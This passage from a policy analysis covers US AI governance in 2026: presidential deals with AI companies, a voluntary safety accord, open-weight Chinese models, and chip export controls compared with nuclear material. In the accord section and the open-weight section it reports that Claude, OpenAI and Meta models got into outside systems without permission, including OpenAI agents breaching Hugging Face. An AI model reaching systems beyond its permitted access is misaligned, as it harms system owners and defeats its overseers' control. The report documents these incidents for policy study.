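Companies get light regulation in return. In the June order, published by the White House, Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The companies also want protection from state law, which is harder for a president to deliver. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Other states now require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

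The administration has taken the companies' side in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill, circulated around the start of June, that would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so companies that want an override need Congress. Until Congress acts, they have a reason to keep the president's support.

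### The June memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the testing order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It benefits companies that cooperate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay". It also requires officials to help willing companies protect their technology, for instance by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and strengthening security at data centres.

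The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, officials must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that agencies "may" end such contracts, but Trump wrote that officials "shall" do so.

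Mondaq's legal analysis *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) reads this as a rule against companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Trump probably meant it that way, but his wording covers only a company's ability to interfere with a system, which Anthropic did not have. To punish a company for a contract term, officials would have to rely on a vaguer policy, such as the one on making frontier models broadly available. They might also cite the policy against "ideological bias", since Trump had already called Anthropic "woke". A company cannot easily tell in advance what would count as a "pattern of conduct", so it has a reason to avoid any quarrel.

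Trump also told agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it makes sense for a government that cannot build the best models to get leverage through its contracts, but notes that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than Trump admits, and asks whether anyone trusts this White House to apply its rules on accountability.

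### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the Accord applies to current models. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. They committed their companies to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

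1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models during training and after release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside.
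4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking followed several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar problems during tests.

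The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four steps requires it to publish the findings or send them to an official.

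In 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary promises to Biden. According to HS Today's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies Make Voluntary Commitments*, these already included testing by outside experts before release. The companies also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, a promise missing from the four layers of 2026. The Accord is stronger on internal management because it gives directors a specific job. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

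The administration and the six companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The dates make the promises easier to check, but the Accord contains no penalty for missing them.

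A company might still face legal consequences for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices and could bring a case against a company that announced audits and never held them, though it would not have to.

### One official on both sides

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can legally require companies to hand over documents.

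Four days later Trump named the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as one of the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads it. The other leaders are Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

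The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the start of February. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the Force will also consider how the government could respond better to hacks and other AI incidents under existing law. The industry listens to the Force's leaders, and one of them, Kupor, comes from the industry. He was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

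There is no public evidence that Ferguson has used the investigation to win concessions for the Force. But a company that deals with both cannot be sure that its answer to one won't affect the other. Anthropic was in an especially awkward position when it joined the meeting on 3 December, less than two weeks after Michael had said on television that it was "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

### Do the companies still act as a check?

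Sceptics think the companies have gained the president's support and given up very little. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Both spoke to the Associated Press, and their comments appear in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, which also notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. On this view, a company that writes its own rules with the president's approval is unlikely to object when one of his agencies misuses its product.

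But several of the companies had asked for stricter rules than Trump gave them. When he signed the testing order in June, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said safety rules should come through "democratic institutions", according to Fortune (2026). Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national regulation. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators unilaterally. Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses an open letter in which employees of AI companies also asked governments to "pace" development.

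A company risks little by asking for regulation from a president who has ruled it out. Hours before the signing on 29 September, Trump promised again that he would "never stifle" the technology. But OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, which is a much bigger sacrifice than asking for rules. So the executives' worries seem at least partly sincere. Zuckerberg was less worried about speed and called the Accord "a significant positive step".

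AI companies that slow development together also risk antitrust liability. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, and that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. The FTC also enforces antitrust law. An administration could ignore such coordination to encourage the companies to cooperate or prosecute it to punish them, but private plaintiffs could sue either way.

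The companies also answer to many authorities besides the president. Crowell & Moring lists state attorneys general, state legislators, congressional committees, foreign governments and private plaintiffs among those now investigating or pursuing AI developers. State law supplies part of what the Accord lacks, since California created a process for validating AI auditors in October. New York's law on frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, the day after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors. A company that did everything Trump wanted would still have to satisfy these other bodies, as well as its shareholders and staff.

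These obligations make it hard for a president to take over a company's general business, but they do much less to restrict what the company does for him. State laws on safety plans and audits deal with the dangers of a model, and no state can regulate how the Pentagon uses one. Foreign regulators care mainly about what the company sells in their own markets. Shareholders may welcome federal contracts. Employees are the most likely to object, but they may not know what an agency does with a model on a classified network. The sceptics are therefore closer to the truth about government use. The company's power to refuse was one of the few outside checks on that use, and the June memorandum gives the company more to lose by refusing.

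### Partners and contractors

General Electric and Union Carbide also worked closely with the government, but on very different terms.

| | Nuclear contractor after 1946 | AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the plant and product | The Atomic Energy Commission | The company |
| Who checked the work | The Commission, by frequent inspection | The company, an auditor it hires, and government testers it lets in |
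| Staff vetting | An FBI investigation, required by law | Government help, if the company wants it |
| After a serious quarrel | Another firm could run the plant | The company keeps its model and its other customers |
| Congress | A joint committee with a legal right to information | No such right under the Accord |

Nuclear contractors depended on the government, but with AI much of the dependence runs the other way. The national security agencies rely on "AI infrastructure it does not own", as Nguyen puts it. The memorandum's insistence on several vendors is an attempt to limit any one vendor's hold over the agencies.

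General Electric's managers had no say in how the government used the bomb because they never owned one. An AI company's consent matters far more, because the company trains the model, decides which requests it refuses and writes the first draft of the terms of use. When a company consents freely, the president can use the technology without paying for its development or asking Congress for a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

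No counterpart to the Joint Committee oversees the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders are all executive officials and report to Trump and Wiles. If those leaders reach a private understanding with the companies, members of Congress will have to learn of it through hearings and subpoenas, which Democratic committee chairs will control from January.

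## Open-weight models and the international spread of AI

The White House can bargain with a company over a model only while the company keeps the weights private. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a president who wanted to control AI in the United States would also have to deal with foreign companies that the White House cannot call in to negotiate.

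### What happens when a developer publishes weights

A model's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. The biggest models need a server full of specialised chips, but users can rent one by the hour. According to *Open-weight models*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Users can also change a model by training it further on their own data.

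The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes those options. Some safeguards are trained into the model and remain in the published weights, but people who hold the weights can often undo them. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could have stopped its own service in June but not other people's copies.

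American companies already use such models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by House Republicans, who found Chinese open-weight models "widely used" across the economy. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, 60 per cent of American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Closed American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

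The House Republicans think OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because the figures omit companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines. But the figures also omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around on price. The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of Chinese models' share of all American AI use.

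### How slowly the bomb spread

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, nine countries have them. Each new nuclear state needed fissile material and a way to deliver a weapon. Klyman and Piliero point out that intelligence agencies closely watch the few countries involved, and that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border. Nobody could watch everyone who downloads an open-weight model. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) concludes that rules for AI have to work at "software speed" and that treaties modelled on arms control may be too slow.

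Spies sped up the Soviet bomb program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers copied it for their first test, but they still had to build a reactor and make the plutonium. A spy who stole the weights of a closed model would have the finished product and would need only enough hardware to run it.

### Imitation and talent

A country can also catch up without the weights of the best model. Researchers publish many of their methods, and Congress has never made AI research secret by default, as it did atomic research in 1946. Open-weight models add to this public knowledge because anyone can study their structure. However, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that their training data and training code usually stay private.

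Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, is harder to stop because the imitator only has to be a customer. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the company's response. Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, a method they had used to extract the model's reasoning. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. The company claims these changes cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders can extract by 90 to 99 per cent, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. It asked other American providers to take the same measures, because distillers would otherwise move to a less protected service.

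American officials tend to explain China's progress by distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies that steal technology this way. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests more simply that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has succeeded because it is very good at its work. The GLM series began in 2021 with a research group at Tsinghua University, so the developers had five years of experience by the time GLM-5 came out. If that explanation is right, American companies could block every distiller and Chinese labs would still make strong models.

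Skilled people can also take what they know elsewhere. A nuclear scientist who changed jobs remained bound by the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, but an AI researcher is normally bound only by a contract with the former employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Governments can block the sale of a company more easily than they can stop an employee from leaving. For example, Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed.

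### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

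The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Index scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as caught up with an older rival if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, a test that a model can pass even if it is probably weaker. When they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the rival's, the lag grew to six months.

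Epoch AI's scores for individual models also suggest that open models trail closed ones by more than four months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. On average, the best closed model was 8 points ahead of the best open one. OpenAI's models took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.

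AISI measured only hacking ability, and compared each open model with the closed models whose performance was most similar. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. One of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warns that it tested few networks, that none had active defenders, and that the open models might have done better with more effort from the testers.

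Later tests suggest a wider gap in hacking. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind. CAISI, the American testing centre, and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

Public excitement has exceeded what these results support. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, admirers thought it could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on tasks a model carries out by itself, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI tested its hacking skills and found it less capable than Opus 4.8, though probably the best open-weight model at the time.

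The trend is also unclear. On Epoch AI's broad index, the gap grew slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. But AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data and found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

### How much time does a restriction buy?

Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. If the best closed model can do a 16-hour task, an open model four months behind can do an 8-hour task, and an open model seven months behind can do a task of nearly 5 hours.

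If a president bars foreigners from the closed model, they have to use the open one, which is a real loss. After four to seven months, though, they can download an open model that also does 16-hour jobs. Even if the order stays in force for years, it keeps that ability from them for only about as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

An order that delays the release for everyone also uses up the American company's lead. The table shows that lead on the day customers get the closed model, measured as the ratio of the longest task it can handle to the longest task the best open model can handle.

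| Delay to the closed model | Open models 4 months behind | Open models 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 18 days, as with Fable 5 | 1.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 30 days, the review in Trump's June order | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 60 days, the maximum in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | No lead | 1.7 times |

If the government delayed every American model by four months, customers might get nothing better than a free Chinese one. But this calculation combines Epoch AI's four-month gap in benchmark scores with a doubling time for the length of tasks. An open model can match a closed one on short questions and still fail at long jobs, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated attacks. The seven-month column is probably the better guide for long tasks.

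The table also assumes that a delay does not affect the developers of open models. If they depend heavily on distillation, keeping a new closed model off the market would slow them down too, and the government would gain more time than the table shows.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that export controls can only delay rivals, and that what matters is how a country uses the delay. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get models with similar abilities and no safeguards. In October, Epoch AI researchers showed that defenders may have little time to do this. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

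### What a president could still do

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is just before publication. A president could try to require American developers to get a licence before they release weights, but current law provides little basis for this. The Commerce Department's export rules generally exclude published technology and software. The Biden administration left open-weight models out of its January 2025 rule on exporting weights, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

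Free speech law is another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could argue that weights are different because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. But releasing weights is still publication, and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publishing.

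Trump has not tried to license open releases. In August officials planned to exempt open models from the White House's voluntary review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports that the review does not cover them so far. The framework was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the things outsiders do not know. If the reports are right, the review leaves out the models that no company can withdraw after release.

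A president could also act against the Chinese developers. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. As of June, the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

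A ban on using Chinese models would be harder to justify and enforce. Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020 under his emergency economic powers, but federal judges blocked him, partly because of the exception for "informational materials". Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky under rules based on the same emergency powers. But antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working without them.

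The evidence for a ban is also thin. Uren calls the House Republicans' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because it warns of dangers that ordinary tests might not detect, and any AI system could have such dangers. He thinks the greater danger is that American labs cannot compete with Chinese models that are good enough and far cheaper. The food delivery company DoorDash told House investigators that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted.

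The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that administration officials discussed a milder step, requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. One such company is Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support.

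Rules on hosting would be more practical. Many businesses use open models through a cloud company, and Amazon's cloud service already offers Z.ai's models. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host a particular model, or make companies liable for harm the model causes. That would deter large firms, which have lawyers and assets to protect, but it would do little about copies on private machines or servers abroad. A president cannot create this liability without Congress. Officials can slow the training of future models by limiting access to chips. In November the Commerce Department restricted data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

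The government has the most freedom to restrict its own purchases. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced a bill on 1 October that would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that companies build on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains a similar ban for the Pentagon. That ban also covers models derived from a banned one by further training or distillation. It could affect SpaceX, a major military contractor that bought Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, because Anysphere's Composer 2 model uses a version of Kimi.

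### Beijing's control over the next release

The Chinese government may have more influence than the president over which open-weight models Americans can download next. On 16 October it published draft rules that would require an export licence for the core technology of its most powerful models, including their weights. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

1. Developers used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. No Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
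2. The model has at least two trillion parameters, meaning individual weights. Only four Chinese models had crossed this line, including Kimi K3.
3. The model ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use. Rankings differ so much that officials could apply this to many models.

China's draft AI export controls would not cover models already published, which gives Chinese companies a reason to release new ones quickly. The commerce ministry also promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If the ministry applied those procedures generously, little would change, but Beijing would have a licensing system that it could tighten at any time. It began requiring companies to register such exports on the day it published the draft.

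*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that, under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence. The Commerce Department did nearly the opposite in June by restricting foreigners' use of Fable 5.

### Models that no supplier can withdraw

Open weights make it harder for a president to control AI, but they also make him less dependent on the companies that sell it. An agency that downloads a model can run it on its own machines for as long as it likes. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, because the provider cannot change or retire the model and receives no data from its use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in July.

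The Pentagon could use an open model, without asking its developer, for the two purposes that Anthropic refused. Some developers attach conditions to their weights, and Epoch AI classes Google's Gemma 4 as open for restricted use only. But a developer would rarely learn what an agency did on a classified network. A developer that sued the federal government for copyright infringement could win money but not a court order to stop the use.

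Agencies have already adopted Meta's Llama models. The main drawback of open models is that they are less capable, which matters a great deal for some work, such as fully autonomous weapons. Amodei thought even Claude too unreliable for these, and a weaker model would probably be worse. But much of mass surveillance is simple reading on a huge scale, such as sorting messages or matching records. A model several months behind the frontier can do that, and price matters more than skill. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A similar price difference in surveillance would make it much cheaper to examine everyone.

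If Congress bans Chinese models from government use, agencies will have fewer good open models to choose from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points below the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. American developers are trying to catch up. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October.

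The House Republicans want the government to help build up American open-weight models so that companies stop turning to Chinese ones. If the plan succeeded, federal agencies would also have strong American models that no company could withhold. A future defence secretary whose supplier refused a request could then use one of them instead.

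## AI chips compared with uranium and plutonium

Running a downloaded open-weight model still requires chips, and training a new model requires vastly more. People who want governments to control AI have therefore looked to chips as a counterpart to fissile material. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold chips from countries that did not join.

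### Why chips look like fissile material

A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers buy. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. A factory for such chips costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a country would struggle to hide one. The chips also have serial numbers, so officials could in principle count them much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium by weight.

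Journalists have already used a serial number to trace chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into a Chinese company that pledged a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan. Exporters need an American licence to send those chips to China. Bloomberg took the rack's serial number from the loan documents, without which it could not have done the search, and used a public warranty database to trace the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Gigabyte says it follows the law, and it is unclear whether the shipment had a licence.

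No government publishes a reliable total either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for its estimate, mainly because nobody knows how many chips Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad. Horowitz and Kahn, who deny that AI has any input as controllable as plutonium, expect Chinese companies to learn to make advanced chips eventually. They also cite large-scale smuggling as evidence that governments cannot fully withhold chips even now.

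The nuclear quantities in the last row of the table are the amounts the IAEA assumes are enough for a country to make one bomb.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A few governments and the contractors they supervise | Mostly one manufacturer and one designer |
| Detection | Large plants, and the material is radioactive | Large factories, but a finished server looks like any other |
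| Lawful users | Licence holders, under inspection | Any American business, for almost any purpose |
| Durability | Half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | Newer chips make it uncompetitive within a few years |
| Substitutes | None for a bomb | More of a weaker chip, rented chips, better algorithms |
| How much is enough | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | About 160,000 chips to train a very large model, about 13 to run one |

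The biggest difficulty for officials is that AI chips have so many lawful users. After 1946 no private American had a legitimate reason to hold a bomb's worth of plutonium, so possession alone was evidence of a crime. A warehouse full of AI chips is ordinary, so an inspector has to find out who uses them and for what.

A Chinese developer can train a model remotely on rented chips in Malaysia, but nobody can build a bomb with plutonium that stays in another country.

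Durability is the only property in this comparison that favours chip control. Stolen plutonium stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted, so the consequences of a single failure are permanent. Smuggled chips go out of date, so a country that relies on them has to smuggle each new generation, and officials who miss one shipment can still stop the next.

### How many chips a model needs

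Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, five times the level at which China's draft rules would require an export licence. The developer uses chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they average 40 per cent of full speed.

1. Ninety days is 90 × 86,400 seconds, or about 7.8 million seconds.
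2. In that time one chip does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3.1×10²¹.
3. Dividing 5×10²⁶ by 3.1×10²¹ gives roughly 160,000 chips.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, because the main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An operator would want a few more chips to hold the text the model is working on, and would probably buy two standard servers with eight chips each.

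Training takes about 160,000 chips, roughly 12,000 times the 13 needed to run a single copy. A president who can keep a country from buying enough chips for training has little hope of keeping it from buying enough to run one copy. But one copy serves only a limited number of people at once, so a government that wanted AI to read every citizen's messages would need many copies. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of a country's AI use, even if they cannot prevent it.

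In the American rule of November 2026, Commerce set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need about 53 years to finish the training run, but they could hold 57 copies of the trillion-parameter model. American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread abroad, according to Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026), and export controls do little to prevent this.

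### Why the president holds the lever

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce used against Fable 5, also gives the executive wide discretion over chips and leaves the courts little room to review its decisions. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the United States also claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan.

Officials can also act on suspicion. In November 2026 they put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing, on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say any occurred. The decision came from a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, all of which answer to the president.

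Congress kept a bigger role in nuclear trade than it has in the trade in AI chips. Before the United States can export reactors or significant amounts of nuclear fuel, it needs a cooperation agreement with the other country, and the president must submit that agreement to Congress, normally for 90 days in session. The president can approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips without submitting anything to Congress.

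### The H20, the H200 and the government's share

Trump has used this discretion both to restrict chip sales and to allow them. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within earlier limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, officials said they would grant the licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20.

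The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications, so the arrangement had a weak legal basis. But the companies best placed to challenge it wanted the licences.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 by the government's measure. This time the government took its share through a 25 per cent tariff. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, Chinese buyers' chips have to go through independent testing in the United States. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, bringing them to the United States for testing made them imports that the government could tax. In January 2026 Commerce replaced its presumption against such sales with a review of each application.

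Commerce had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese-linked companies by 11 May, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips to one developer, it could have carried out five of the training runs worked out above at the same time.

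Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia described its shipments as "limited" and said in November that they had stopped. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push companies towards Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A large number are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, however. For several months, China's government may have kept out more of these chips than the American government did.

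Nvidia also tried to shape the conditions on the sales. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, invoked Trump on a January call with more than a dozen officials. The draft conditions required chip sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. Commerce said agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies.

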